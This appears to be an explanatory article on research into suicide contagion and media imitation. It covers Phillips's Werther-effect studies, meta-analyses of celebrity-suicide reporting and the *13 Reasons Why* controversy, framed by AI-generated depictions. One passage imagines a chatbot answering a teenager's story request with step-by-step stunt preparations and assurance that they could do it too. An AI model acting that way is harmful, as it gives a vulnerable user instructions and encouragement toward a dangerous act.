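# Imitation and contagion risks from AI-generated depictions of dangerous acts

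## What media imitation is and how it is measured

*Anyone who is thinking about suicide or self-harm, or who is worried about someone else, can talk to a trained listener now. In the United States and Canada, call or text 988. In the United Kingdom and Ireland, call Samaritans free on 116 123. In Australia, call Lifeline on 13 11 14. The International Association for Suicide Prevention keeps a directory of crisis centres in other countries. If a life is in immediate danger, call the local emergency number.*

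Media imitation means copying an act seen, read about or heard about in a news report, film, book or online post. Researchers have studied it most closely for suicide, and also for aggression, self-harm and dangerous stunts. Nearly all of their evidence comes from older media, but AI models can now depict the same acts. A video generator is an AI model that makes videos from a written or visual prompt. A chatbot is a program, today usually built on an AI language model, that converses with its user. A companion chatbot is designed to act as a friend, partner or character over many conversations.

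### Imitation, contagion and clusters

Imitation is doing an act because one has seen, read or heard of someone else doing it. Contagion is a rise in the number of times an act occurs in a population after exposure to earlier instances of it. Either can occur without the other. For example, in 1897 the sociologist Émile Durkheim accepted that some people imitate suicides but doubted that they do so often enough to change a country's suicide rate.

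Researchers have used the word "contagion" loosely. *Suicide Contagion* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 340 publications. A fifth of them used "contagion" to mean a cluster, an unusual number of similar acts close together in time or place. Over two thirds used it for some mechanism behind clusters, most often imitation, and 11% gave no clear definition. Cheng and colleagues object that the first usage is circular, because it assumes that acts close together must be connected and then infers contagion from that connection. In their view, neither clusters nor jumps in the suicide rate after a publicised death prove that suicide passes from one person to another.

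A cluster of suicides is not by itself evidence of imitation, because people under the same pressure can come to harm in the same months without copying one another. In the late 2000s, a number of employees of France Télécom, the former state telephone company, died by suicide, and a 2009 Reuters headline reported that the chief executive had vowed to end the "contagion". A trade union filed a criminal complaint that December. ETUI's *France Télécom ‘They really threw a spanner in the works’* (2023), an account from a trade union research institute, reports that the four-year investigation found "institutional psychological harassment". The investigation identified 39 cases: 19 suicides, 12 attempted suicides and eight people with symptoms of depression. No single cause explains a suicide, and the finding does not rule out that news of earlier deaths affected some employees.

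Better recording can also produce an apparent wave. Two unions at the company set up an observatory in 2009 to monitor the effects of its restructuring on staff, according to Eurofound's *Company and ex boss face investigation*. Once someone keeps a list, deaths that would earlier have gone unconnected appear together, and the list can grow while the number of deaths stays the same. Chance can produce an apparent wave too. The Independent cautioned that the alleged "epidemic" should be seen in the context of France's comparatively high suicide rate. In a country where 15 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year, a hypothetical company of 100,000 should expect about 15 deaths a year, and random variation alone will bring 20 or more in roughly one year out of eight. If the country has many large employers, at least one will nearly always be having such a year.

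In *Teenage suicide cluster formation and contagion*, Johansson, Lindqvist and Eriksson (2006) therefore separate statistical clusters from contagious ones, and count a rise as a statistical cluster only if it is significant, not just above average. Another alternative to imitation among friends is that people tend to befriend others who resemble them, so a group may have shared the same troubles before anything happened to any of its members. In *Risk factors associated with suicide clusters in Australian youth*, Hill, Spittal and colleagues (2020) traced links between 117 young people in 51 clusters to weigh this explanation, called assortative relating, against social transmission.

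The Werther effect is a rise in suicides after media depictions of suicide. The American sociologist David Phillips coined the name in the 1970s, after Goethe's 1774 novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, whose readers had reportedly copied its hero's suicide. The Papageno effect is a fall in suicidal thoughts or suicides after stories of people who coped with a crisis. It is named after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who comes through a suicidal crisis after three boys talk to him (Domaradzki, 2021, *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect*). Safe messaging means rules for speaking about suicide and self-harm to lower the risk of imitation and encourage people to seek help. The best-known example is guidelines for journalists, which advise against sensational language and details of method.

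### How watching could lead to doing

Most explanations start from the idea that people learn much of their behaviour by watching others, including how to respond to distress. The psychologist Ladd Wheeler gave a narrower account in 1966, which Cheng and colleagues summarise. In it, a person who already wants to do something but holds back sees someone else do it without punishment, and then no longer holds back. On this account, a depiction does not create the wish to act, and most viewers would be unaffected.

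Identification with the person shown may strengthen what viewers learn. Domaradzki distinguishes "horizontal" identification, with people of one's own age, sex or situation, from "vertical" identification, with people one admires, such as celebrities. Depictions may also make an act seem a normal, accepted way of coping with adversity. For *The influence of online images on self-harm*, Jacob, Evans and Scourfield (2017) interviewed 21 people in Wales aged 16 to 24 who had harmed themselves. The interviewees described the internet as normalising self-harm. Finally, a report that describes a method may make that method come to mind more easily in a later crisis. Pitman, Fink and Whitley (2021) call this "cognitive availability" in *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales*.

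These mechanisms overlap, but they predict different things. If availability drives imitation, the method in the report should become more common, though the total number of suicides may not change. If identification drives it, suicides should rise most among people who resemble the person who died. Normalisation should work more slowly and could affect people who never saw the original report, because they live among others who did. Few studies can distinguish these patterns in individuals. Cheng and colleagues found that researchers studying imitation had rarely checked whether the people they counted were already suicidal or otherwise vulnerable before the exposure.

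### Bandura's experiments

Learning by watching has the best experimental support of the four, and much of it goes back to Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford University. *Transmission of Aggression Through Imitation of Aggressive Models* (Bandura, Ross and Ross, 1961) tested 36 boys and 36 girls from the university's nursery school, with an average age of four years and four months. The experimenter and a teacher first rated how aggressive the children usually were. The researchers then put children with similar scores in groups of three and randomly assigned one child in each group to watch an aggressive adult, one to watch a quiet adult and one to watch nobody.

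Each child sat in a corner making pictures while, across the room, the aggressive adult spent most of ten minutes attacking a large inflatable doll, using a sequence of odd acts and set phrases. The acts and phrases were deliberately odd because many children will punch such a doll without any example, so only behavior they were unlikely to invent themselves could count as imitation. The experimenter then led the child to a room of attractive toys, waited about two minutes until the child was absorbed, and said she was saving these toys for other children. The frustrated child then went to a last room with a smaller doll and a mixture of toys, where observers behind a one-way mirror scored the child's behavior in every five-second interval for 20 minutes.

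All but two of the 24 children who had watched the aggressive adult performed some of the distinctive acts, while about 70% of the other children scored zero for imitation. A third of the first group also repeated the adult's harmless remarks, which no child in the other groups made. This suggests that the children were copying the adult and were not just generally excited. The groups did not differ in how often they punched the doll or played aggressively with toy guns, which children do anyway. Watching a quiet man may also have reduced aggression, since children who had done so were less aggressive on several measures than children who had watched nobody. However, Bandura and colleagues warned that comparing such small subgroups can produce chance findings.

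The models in this experiment were in the same room as the children. Bandura, Ross and Ross (1963) then used filmed models in *Imitation of film-mediated aggressive models*. Galanaki and Malafantis (2022) summarise the series in *Albert Bandura's experiments on aggression modeling in children*. They report that children also copied adults on film and cartoon figures, and were less likely to behave aggressively if they had seen the model punished.

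It is unclear how far these results apply outside the laboratory. The doll was a toy made for hitting, and no child hurt anyone. The narration of Macmillan's *Bandura's Bobo Doll*, a teaching film, replies that trainers also test bombardiers on simulated targets rather than real cities. That is a fair reply if the question is whether the children had learned the acts, but it does not settle whether they would have used them on a playmate at home a month later, with a parent likely to object. The experimenters had also deliberately provoked the children just before the test. Galanaki and Malafantis add that the children were among unfamiliar adults in unfamiliar rooms, and that their imitation looks playful. (Their own explanation is psychoanalytic, and they concede that no research data support it.) Demand characteristics are another problem. *The Game Within the Game*, a 2024 paper on video-game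 studies, defines these as the cues from which participants can guess a researcher's aims. A four-year-old who has seen an adult beat a doll in a university playroom may conclude that children are supposed to do the same there.

Researchers still disagree about whether violent media make aggressive behaviour more likely. *Apples, Oranges, and the Burden of Proof* defends the view that they do, while Psychiatric Times' *New Evidence Suggests Media Violence Effects May Be Minimal* describes the links to children's aggression as less clear than scholars once thought. Bandura's results show that young children can learn a new act from a film and repeat it soon afterwards, but not how many viewers of any age will copy a dangerous act in ordinary life.

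### Rate ratios and interrupted time series

Researchers cannot ethically run an experiment with suicide or serious injury as the outcome, so they use records of whole populations. Their usual measure is the rate ratio, which is the rate of an event after exposure divided by the rate expected without it. A ratio of 1 means no change. Pitman and colleagues quote a ratio of 1.13 from a meta-analysis for the period after extensive reporting of suicides, which means the suicide rate was 13% higher than expected.

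Most of the difficulty lies in estimating the expected number. In an invented example, hospitals in a region treated 100 injuries from a stunt in June, a film showing the stunt came out on 1 July, and the hospitals treated 121 in July. Without the film, the region should have expected 110 in July, because the injuries had been rising by two a month for years and summer weather regularly adds another eight that month. The rate ratio is therefore 121 divided by 110, or 1.10. Dividing by the June count instead would give 1.21, roughly doubling the apparent increase.

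The remaining excess may be due to chance. If the true average for such a July is 110 injuries, the count will fall between about 90 and 130 in 95 Julys out of 100, and 121 is well inside that range. If 1,100 injuries were expected across ten similar regions and 1,210 were observed, the ratio would be the same but the evidence would be much stronger, because chance would seldom push the total above about 1,165.

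An interrupted time series is a study design that compares counts after an event with the counts that earlier trends and seasons predict. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, give the standard equation:

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁T + β₂Xₜ + β₃TXₜ

Y is the outcome at time t, T is the time elapsed since the start of the study, and X is 0 before the event and 1 after it. β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the trend before the event, β₂ is the step at the event, and β₃ is the change in slope afterwards. For counts, researchers usually fit the equation on a logarithmic scale. If the model has a step but no change in slope, the rate ratio is then e^β₂. Lopez Bernal and colleagues use Italy's 2005 ban on smoking in public places as a worked example, with 59 months of hospital admissions for acute coronary events.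 The ratio was 0.894, a fall of 11%, and adjusting for season changed it only slightly, to 0.885.

With this design, researchers who choose between a step, a slope and a delay after seeing the data can easily mistake noise for an effect, so they should choose beforehand. Something else may also have happened in the same month, or the authorities may have changed how they record the outcome. A comparison group that the event could not have affected helps with both of these problems.

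Pitman and colleagues applied the design to suicides in England and Wales after the death of the American actor Robin Williams in August 2014. Their model used figures from January 2000 to July 2014 to predict 1,949 suicides over the following five months. The authorities recorded 2,051, about 5% more, a difference that could be due to chance. October was the only month above its predicted range, but the previous October had also been high. Similar studies had found rises of about 10% in the United States, Canada and Australia. The result for England and Wales does not rule out an effect of the coverage, since a small rise would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

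These figures all describe groups, not individuals. Pitman and colleagues point out that the people who died may not have been the people who saw the coverage. In the invented example of 121 injuries, even if the film caused the excess of 11, the hospital records wouldn't show which 11 patients those were or whether they had watched it. Many of the other 110 may have seen the film and would have been hurt anyway. The 11 is also a net figure, because the film could have prompted 20 injuries and prevented nine others. To learn what one person saw and what it meant to them, investigators need other evidence, such as interviews, viewing histories or message logs. Even a complete log can't show what that person would have done if they hadn't seen it.

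Evidence about individuals and evidence about populations can also disagree. *Impact of Web-Based Sharing and Viewing of Self-Harm–Related Videos and Photographs* (Marchant, Hawton and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 studies of young people and found some signs of imitation, but time-series analyses did not support them. One of the studies, of emergency departments in Ontario, found no rise in visits for suicidal behaviour that it could link to the publicity around a Canadian teenager's video after her death in 2012. Interviews with a few people can reveal an influence too rare to noticeably change a provincial total, but they can also mislead because people are sometimes wrong about why they did something.

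### Depiction, instruction and encouragement

Content about a dangerous act can show it (depiction), explain how to do it (instruction), or urge someone to do it (encouragement). Marchant and colleagues separated instruction from encouragement when they classified harmful influences, and a study in their review shows why that is sensible. It examined 40 YouTube videos of first-aid tips for people who self-harm. Most of the videos neither encouraged nor discouraged self-harm, but several contained instructions for it. A dare does the opposite, encouraging an act without explaining how to do it.

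A single item can combine depiction, instruction and encouragement. A short video of a bicycle stunt might show the jump, explain in a voice-over how to set it up, and dare viewers in the caption to try it by the weekend. A chatbot might also combine all three when a teenager asks only for a story about the same stunt. The reply might describe a character making the jump, go through the character's preparations in an order the teenager could follow, and end by assuring the teenager that they could do it too.

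Depictions, instructions and encouragement each need their own evidence. The children in Bandura's experiments saw a depiction, and nobody told them to learn or repeat it. Studies of news coverage deal with reports that a person has died, often mixed with details of how, so a rise in deaths afterwards is not enough to show whether the report or the details mattered. Neither kind of study tests what happens when a source addresses one person, answers what that person has just written, and urges them on. A measured effect of depictions therefore cannot be used to estimate the effect of instructions, and finding no effect of depictions would not show that instructions are safe. Likewise, if a chatbot's urging contributed to someone's death, it would not follow that a film showing the same act is dangerous to its audience.

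## News coverage of celebrity suicides

Researchers have studied imitation of celebrity suicides reported in the news more closely than any other kind of media imitation. The date of each death is known, nearly everyone hears about it, and most countries count suicides by month or by day, so researchers can compare the figures before and after.

### Phillips's front-page stories

David Phillips made the first large comparison of suicide news with suicide deaths in *The influence of suggestion on suicide* (Phillips, 1974). He collected the suicides that the New York Times reported on its front page between 1947 and 1967. Because American statistics gave only monthly totals, he compared the month of each story with the average of the same month in the years before and after. If a story appeared after the 23rd, he used the following month instead. In November 1965, for instance, 1,710 Americans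 died by suicide. The neighbouring Novembers had 1,639 and 1,665, an average of 1,652, so the excess was 58. This method controls for the season and any steady trend.

Suicides exceeded the expected number in 26 of 33 cases. If the stories had made no difference, each case would have been like a coin toss, and 26 or more heads in 33 tosses come up about seven times in 10,000.

The timing of the suicides was also consistent with imitation. Suicides were not unusually high in the month before a story. When a story ran in the first half of a month, 98% of the excess over two months fell in that same month; when it ran later, only 47% did. Phillips also counted how many days each story spent on the front page of the New York Daily News. The average excess was 25 suicides for stories that never appeared there, 29 for one day, 35 for two, 83 for three and 198 for four. However, only five of the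 publicized suicides spent two or more days on the front page, and only one, that of a film star, spent four. In England and Wales, suicides averaged 13.5% above the expected number after the two stories that reached the front page of the Daily Mirror, and 2.7% below it after the others.

Durkheim argued that imitation only hastens suicides that would have happened anyway. If it hastened them by a few weeks, suicides should drop below the usual number soon after the initial rise. Phillips found no such drop, though he conceded that some people might otherwise have died a year or more later.

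The expected number is the weak point, because a recession that raised suicides in the year of a story would push every month of that year above the average of the years on either side. Domaradzki notes that several later researchers preferred an economic explanation, and that one of them, Wasserman, re-examined Phillips's data and found a link only for celebrity suicides. But a recession should also have raised the figure for the month before the story, and in Phillips's data that month was normal.

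### The 2020 meta-analysis

Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues (2020), in *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, pooled studies published up to September 2019. They included only studies that counted deaths before and after reports of real rather than fictional suicides, with a follow-up of two months or less. Thirty-one studies qualified.

They then judged how much each study's design could have distorted its result, looking mainly at whether the researchers had enough earlier data and had accounted for trends, seasons and other causes. They rated 20 studies at moderate risk of bias, 11 at serious risk, including Phillips's, and none at low risk. Each main result uses a different subset of the 20 studies at moderate risk and excludes the rest. The widely quoted 13% comes from 14 of those 20 studies, and the 30% from 11 of them.

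| Subject of the news reports | Deaths counted | Studies | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide of any celebrity | All suicides | 14 | 1.13 | 1.08 to 1.18 |
| Suicide of an entertainer | All suicides | 6 | 1.17 | 1.12 to 1.23 |
| Suicide of another type of celebrity | All suicides | 8 | 1.08 | 1.04 to 1.12 |
| Method a celebrity used | Suicides by that method | 11 | 1.30 | 1.18 to 1.44 |
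| Suicide in general, per extra article | All suicides | 5 | 1.002 | 0.997 to 1.008 |

The confidence interval is the range of true values that would fit the data reasonably well. If the expected number of suicides in a country in the weeks after a celebrity's death is 1,000, a ratio of 1.13 means 130 more, with an interval of 80 to 180 more. Half of the 14 studies counted deaths for 28 days or longer.

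The last row of the table is on a different scale because it gives the change for one additional article, usually on the next day. If 20 extra articles appeared and each multiplied the rate by the same amount, the ratio would be 1.04, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.17, so a 13% rise would still be possible. Four of the five studies came from Taiwan or Hong Kong, and they combined reports of every kind. For this reason, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues did not rule out an association for particular types of story, although they found none for general reporting.

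About 84% of the variation between the results of the 14 celebrity studies reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to what will follow any particular death. Studies of a single celebrity gave a ratio of 1.17, and studies of several celebrities gave 1.08. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues think the ratio was higher in the single-celebrity studies because these mostly covered entertainers whom the whole public knew.

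Selection could produce the same gap, because a researcher is more likely to write a paper about one death if suicides rose after it, whereas a study of every celebrity death in a period includes those with no rise afterwards. Domaradzki cites two studies that each covered several deaths. In South Korea, 3 of 11 celebrity suicides had a significant effect on the national suicide rate, and in France, researchers found an effect after 2 of 6.

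### Switching between methods

A rise in suicides by the reported method does not by itself show that more people died, because some people may have switched from other methods. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 expected deaths would have been by the reported method. At a ratio of 1.30, that number rises to 390. If the extra 90 people would otherwise have died by another method, deaths by other methods fall from 700 to 610 and the total stays at 1,000.

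Switching methods can't explain a rise in total suicides in the same way, because it would add deaths only if some people who would have survived an attempt died instead. The 13% therefore matters more than the 30% in judging whether news coverage causes additional deaths.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2013), in *The Werther Effect of Two Celebrity Suicides*, measured suicides by the celebrity's method and by all other methods after the deaths of a South Korean actress in October 2008 and a former president in May 2009. In the six weeks after the actress died, the rate ratio was 1.89 for the method she had used and 1.02 for all others. If people had merely switched methods, the ratio for other methods should have been well below 1, so most of the excess deaths appear to have been additional.

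The figures for the former president are harder to interpret. Suicides by his method rose from 112 in the three weeks before his death to 180 in the three weeks after, while total suicides rose only from 1,179 to 1,236. Suicides by other methods fell by 11, which is consistent with a few people switching methods, but chance could easily produce so small a fall. The adjusted model in the same paper instead gives ratios of about 1.5 both for his method and for other methods. Those two ratios can't both be right if the weekly ratios for all suicides are correct, because those never exceed 1.28.

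Pitman and colleagues had no data on the methods used in suicides in England and Wales after Robin Williams's death. They thought it implausible that an equal fall in other methods had hidden a rise in one.

### Why results differ between countries

The South Korean results are among the largest. Suicides nationwide rose from 283 in the week before the actress died to 515 in the week after. After adjusting for season, weather and unemployment, Kim, Park and colleagues found a ratio of 1.73 for the first week, falling to 1.24 by the sixth. The increase was greater among women than men, and greatest among people in their twenties, whose rate doubled. For the former president, the ratio began at 1.28 and stayed significantly high for four weeks. Three leading newspapers printed 905 articles about the actress in three weeks and 360 about him, and their coverage of her was more uniformly affectionate.

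Later results from the same country are smaller. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *The Werther effect following the suicides of three korean celebrities (2017–2018)*, studied the deaths of three young singers, one in December 2017 and two in the autumn of 2019. Their abstract gives increases of 1.21, 1.30 and 1.28 times, each of which is the highest of ten weekly ratios rather than an average. Suicides averaged 244 a week over the ten weeks after the first death, compared with 236 in the same weeks of other years, a difference that chance could explain.

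The other two peaks reflect a single rise, because the tenth week after the second singer's death and the fourth week after the third singer's were almost the same week in mid-December 2019. The evidence for 2019 does not depend on that week, however. In the first two weeks after the second singer died, before the third death, the ratios were 1.17 and 1.18, and among people aged 10 to 29 the rate doubled in the first week.

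Robin Williams's death in August 2014 allows a comparison of one event across countries. In the United States, Fink, Santaella-Tenorio and Keyes (2018), in *Increase in suicides the months after the death of Robin Williams*, predicted 16,849 suicides from August to December and counted 18,690. They report the excess of 1,841 as 9.85%, which is its share of the deaths that occurred. A rate ratio uses the expected number instead, which gives a rise of 10.9%. A rise of that size in England and Wales would have meant about 210 extra deaths. The excess there was about 100 and was not statistically significant, so the two results differ less than the descriptions "a rise" and "no rise" suggest.

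Much of the contrast with South Korea comes from the different lengths of time over which researchers counted suicides. In the six weeks of raised ratios after the actress's death, the extra suicides added up to about 2.6 times the number expected in a normal week. If the count had covered five months and the remaining weeks had been normal, those deaths would have been a rise of 12%, close to the American figure. Over the first four weeks alone, the rise was 52%.

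Pitman and colleagues also suggest that Williams was less popular in Britain, where his film *Mrs. Doubtfire* took $0.55 per head at the box office, compared with $0.84 in the United States and Canada. British coverage may have been more restrained, but journalists at the time criticised one another for breaking the guidelines, and nobody had systematically analysed the British reports. Middle-aged men may have had better access to help. The 40-to-49 age group was the only one with fewer deaths than predicted, 466 against 493, but that difference is too small to prove much. Coroners' increasing use of narrative verdicts, which describe a death without classifying it, could also have kept some suicides out of the statistics. Pitman and colleagues call these explanations speculative.

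### An epidemic model

In *Quantifying suicide contagion at population scale* (2024), Jeffrey Shaman, Katherine Keyes and other researchers at Columbia University tried to estimate the spread of suicidal thoughts through the population by adapting the kind of model that epidemiologists use for infections. No agency counts this spread.

Such a model divides a population into groups and moves people between them over time. In the simplest version, the number of new cases per day is βSI/N, where S is the number of susceptible people, I is the number who can pass the condition on, N is the whole population, and β is the transmission rate. Doubling the number of people who can pass the condition on doubles the number of new cases, so an outbreak accelerates until people recover or few susceptible people remain. For suicide, the corresponding assumption is that familiarity with someone who has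 had suicidal thoughts, made an attempt or died can induce suicidal thoughts in another person.

The researchers applied their model to the periods after celebrity suicides in 2014 and 2018, using call volumes to the national crisis line and official death records. Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health reports that suicidal thoughts and behaviour increased greatly on both occasions. Calls and deaths returned to normal after about two weeks, according to Powers Health's *Are Celebrity Suicides Contagious Among Regular Folk* (2024).

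A good fit would not prove that suicidal thoughts pass from person to person. Millions of people heard the news within hours, and the totals would also have risen and then faded if each of them had reacted separately. Call counts are also ambiguous because news reports of a suicide often print the crisis line's number, so calls can rise because more people know whom to call, which is the purpose of printing it. Medical Xpress (2024) says that researchers still need models that account for media and public health outreach, and models of particular communities.

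The two-week estimate is also hard to reconcile with the five-month American excess, although Keyes worked on both studies. About 1,540 suicides were expected in the United States in any two weeks of that autumn. The rate would have had to more than double for all 1,841 extra deaths to occur within two weeks. Either the effect of Williams's death lasted longer than the model's estimate, or much of the excess had another cause.

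The Columbia team hopes a model like this could eventually guide a rapid response after a celebrity's death. For now, the data arrive too late because neither call volumes nor death records are available in real time.

### Objections to the Werther effect

Some critics suspect that studies with striking results were more likely to be published. The 2020 meta-analysis offers some support for this. Without such a bias, the results of small studies should scatter evenly around the average. Among the 14 celebrity studies, too few results fell between no effect and the average, and a statistical test confirmed the imbalance. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues accept that the true figure may be lower than 13%. The estimate fell to 10% when they added studies at serious risk of bias, and also when they kept only one of three studies of Williams's death, but neither check can correct for unpublished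 studies. They found no such imbalance among the studies of reported methods.

Other critics complain that too few studies find an effect. Domaradzki cites an earlier meta-analysis by the sociologist Steven Stack in which only 36% of 419 findings showed imitation. In Domaradzki's own review, 69 of 98 original studies found a harmful effect, 16 found none, nine had mixed results and four found a protective effect. Neither count settles much, because small studies often miss a real effect of 5% or 10%. Such a count would also list England and Wales as "no effect" even though deaths there were higher than predicted.

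Confounding is a more serious problem for the American result than for the South Korean one. The South Korean actress died during the worst weeks of the global financial crisis, which could have raised suicides, but an economic slump is unlikely to nearly double a country's suicides from one week to the next. It also would not make people more likely to use the method reported in that week's newspapers. The American excess in 2014, 11% over five months, is much easier to attribute to something else that happened that autumn, or to a forecast that was slightly too low.

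Suicides might rise after a celebrity's suicide because people are grieving, in which case a death from illness would have the same effect. Phillips tested this with the deaths of eight American presidents, none of them by suicide. Suicides rose after five and fell after three, which is what chance would produce. They were 1.6% above the expected number after John F. Kennedy's assassination, compared with 12% after the film star's suicide a year earlier. The test is weak because eight cases are few and Kennedy died on 22 November, so the month that Phillips counted included little more than a week of mourning. The figures on methods are better evidence, because grief does not explain why people would use the celebrity's method while deaths by other methods stayed level. Grief and imitation may also work together, since someone who mourns an actress is likely to identify with her.

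The last objection is that harmful and helpful effects can offset each other in a national total. Domaradzki describes an American study by Romer, Jamieson and Jamieson in which suicides rose overall after news reports, especially among younger people, but fell among those aged 25 to 44. None of the studies in the 2020 meta-analysis sorted reports by how well they followed guidelines, so the 1.002 for general reporting may average the effects of harmful and helpful stories. The evidence that stories can help is mixed. Domaradzki cites one study in which suicides fell briefly after reports of people who had coped with a crisis, and another that found no such benefit. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis of a separate question, whether better reporting lowers deaths.

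The deaths in the 2020 meta-analysis occurred between 1947 and 2016, and many of the studies measured exposure by counting newspaper articles. Newspaper counts have since become a poor measure of exposure. In a 2021 South Korean survey cited by Kim, Lee and colleagues, 9% of people read the news in newspapers, 79% followed it through internet portals and 45% through social networks. Researchers have begun to study how the news spreads online. *Online propagation of emotions*, from December 2025, examines how users reshare posts after celebrity suicides.

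## 13 Reasons Why and other fictional suicides

The Werther effect takes its name from a novel, but researchers know much less about fictional suicides than about those in the news. Most of the better evidence concerns one television drama, *13 Reasons Why*. Netflix released all 13 episodes of the first season on 31 March 2017. The story follows a 17-year-old girl who has died by suicide and left recordings for the people she blames, and the last episode originally showed her death explicitly.

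Suicide-prevention organisations objected at once. Besides showing a method, the series presented seeking help as futile and the girl's death as achieving something. It attributed her death almost entirely to other people's cruelty and neglect, and because she kept narrating after she died, it could hardly convey that death is final. *Association Between the Release of Netflix’s 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates* (Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues, 2020) reports that the makers believed showing how painful suicide is would deter viewers. Netflix put warnings on three episodes and launched a website listing sources of help.

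### Suicides after the release

Two American groups and one Canadian group used interrupted time series to study suicides after the release. Bridge and colleagues used monthly US figures from 2013 to 2017. Niederkrotenthaler, Stack and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Increased Youth Suicides in the United States*, used figures going back to 1999 and 1.4 million tweets about the series to help choose which months to count. Most people who tweeted about it that spring first did so in April, and interest had almost gone by the end of June. Sinyor, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Suicides in Young People in Ontario*, studied Ontario, Canada's most populous province.

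| Study | Place and ages | Months of 2017 | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge and colleagues | United States, 10 to 17 | April | 1.29 | 1.09 to 1.53 |
| Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues | United States, 10 to 19 | April to June | 1.13 | 1.06 to 1.21 |
| Sinyor and colleagues | Ontario, under 30 | April to December | 1.18 | Not reported |

The American studies analyzed the same event using the same death records, so they support each other less than studies from two countries would. Neither found a significant rise in suicides among older people. Bridge and colleagues also checked homicides, since a general worsening of young people's lives might raise both suicides and homicides. They found a homicide ratio of 1.01 for ages 10 to 17, which is almost no increase.

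The study estimates 195 extra suicides in that age group between April and December, about 17% more than forecast. Its interval of 168 to 222 is much too narrow. It would be right if 195 were a simple count, but 195 is the difference between a forecast and about 1,350 recorded deaths. Chance variation in the recorded deaths alone gives a range of roughly 120 to 270, before allowing for any error in the forecast.

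Both American groups expected the series to affect girls most, because they would identify with its heroine. Bridge and colleagues found a significant rise in suicides only among boys, with a ratio of 1.35. The ratio for girls was 1.15 (confidence interval 0.89 to 1.50). Chance could easily account for the gap, because only about 36 girls a month had died by suicide before the release. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, who included 18- and 19-year-olds, found rises of 12% among boys and 22% among girls. It is therefore unclear from the American figures whether the series affected one sex more.

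Deaths by the method shown in the series were too few for any of the three groups to analyse. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found that the American rise was largely in deaths by a different method, and suggested that imitation of the scene might appear in records of attempts instead. That is possible, but the death records contain no sign of anyone copying the scene. The series could still have raised the total through a more general influence, such as making suicide seem a normal response to bullying.

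In Ontario, 264 young people died by suicide, compared with the 224 predicted by the main model. A second model estimated an excess of 4.9 deaths a month, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.081). Compared with the previous three years, deaths rose by 24% among teenagers and by 23% among people in their twenties. Sinyor and colleagues say this similarity supports studying everyone under 30. However, it fits poorly with the American results, in which only teenagers' deaths rose significantly. Something else that affected young people in Ontario that year would also explain the similarity as well as the series does.

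### The dispute over March

Suicides among Americans aged 10 to 17 were already above Bridge and colleagues' forecast in March, although the series was available only on the last day of that month. Daniel Romer, research director of the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, emphasized this in a critique of their study. *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide* (Romer, 2020) adjusted the same figures for the long-term trend and for the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble one another. Boys' suicides were still significantly high in April, but no higher than in March, and Romer found no increase over the three months from April to June. Girls' suicides rose only in April, and not significantly. Romer thought that youth suicide had been climbing since 2008 and that the forecast had underestimated how steeply.

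Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Comment*, reply that Netflix was showing trailers throughout March, that Romer's own analysis reproduced their April result, and that boys could have identified with a male character who attempts suicide. Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"*, answers that trailers were unlikely to have as large an effect as the series, and that Google searches about suicide did not noticeably rise until after the release. Romer is more persuasive on this point, because the objections to the series were to what happens in its episodes, which almost nobody could have seen in March.

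The reanalysis also has a weakness, because Romer estimated the trend from all 60 months, including the nine after the release. If the series had raised suicides for the rest of the year, Romer would have counted part of that rise as trend and removed it. Romer's failure to find a lasting effect is therefore weaker evidence than the comparison between March and April.

*Seasonal changes in adolescent suicide explain controversial 13 reasons why findings*, from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, describes Romer's later analysis of weekly figures from 2013 to 2018. Adolescent suicides rise each spring and drop during the summer holidays. After adjusting for this pattern and the longer trend, Romer found no effect of the series. Seasonal changes don't fully explain the earlier findings, however, because both American groups had already adjusted for them. Bridge and colleagues had only four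 earlier springs to estimate the usual rise, while Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues had 18. In *Letter to the Editor*, Romer (2023) defends the conclusion against critics by returning to the March figures, which none of the published replies convincingly explains.

### Searches, hospital visits and viewers' accounts

Other researchers looked for effects other than death. *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality* (Guinovart, Cobo and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 27 studies of the series and found reports of both harm and benefit, but no study that could establish a cause. For instance, Google searches containing the word "suicide" were 19% higher than expected in the 19 days after the release. Searches for how to die rose, but so did searches for a helpline number (21%) and for suicide prevention (23%).

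Estimates of the increase in emergency visits for self-harm in Ontario depend heavily on the baseline. In the three months after the release of *13 Reasons Why*, visits by people aged 10 to 45 were 6.4% above the number that a time-series model predicted. A comparison with the year before, which does not account for any rise already under way, gives increases of 17% to 25%, depending on the age group.

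A few studies asked viewers how the series had affected them. Of 87 young people who came to an American emergency department in a suicidal crisis, about half had seen the series, and half of those believed it had increased their risk. In a much larger survey of people who had "liked" the series on Facebook, 16.5% of those with earlier suicidal thoughts reported more such thoughts after watching, while 59% reported fewer. Neither sample represents viewers in general, since the first group was already in crisis and the second consisted of fans.

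Romer and colleagues instead questioned a panel of young adults before and after the second season. Compared with people who had not watched, those who watched all of it had a lower suicide risk afterwards, while those who stopped partway had a higher risk. People may have stopped because the story was making them feel worse, which would make watching the full season look safer than it was. Even so, helpful and harmful effects may have partly offset each other here too.

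### The 2021 meta-analysis and Ferguson's objection

*Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues, 2021) applied the methods of the news meta-analysis to fiction. Only 12 studies qualified, six of suicide deaths and six of suicide attempts. The paper rated two studies in each group at moderate risk of bias and the other eight at serious risk.

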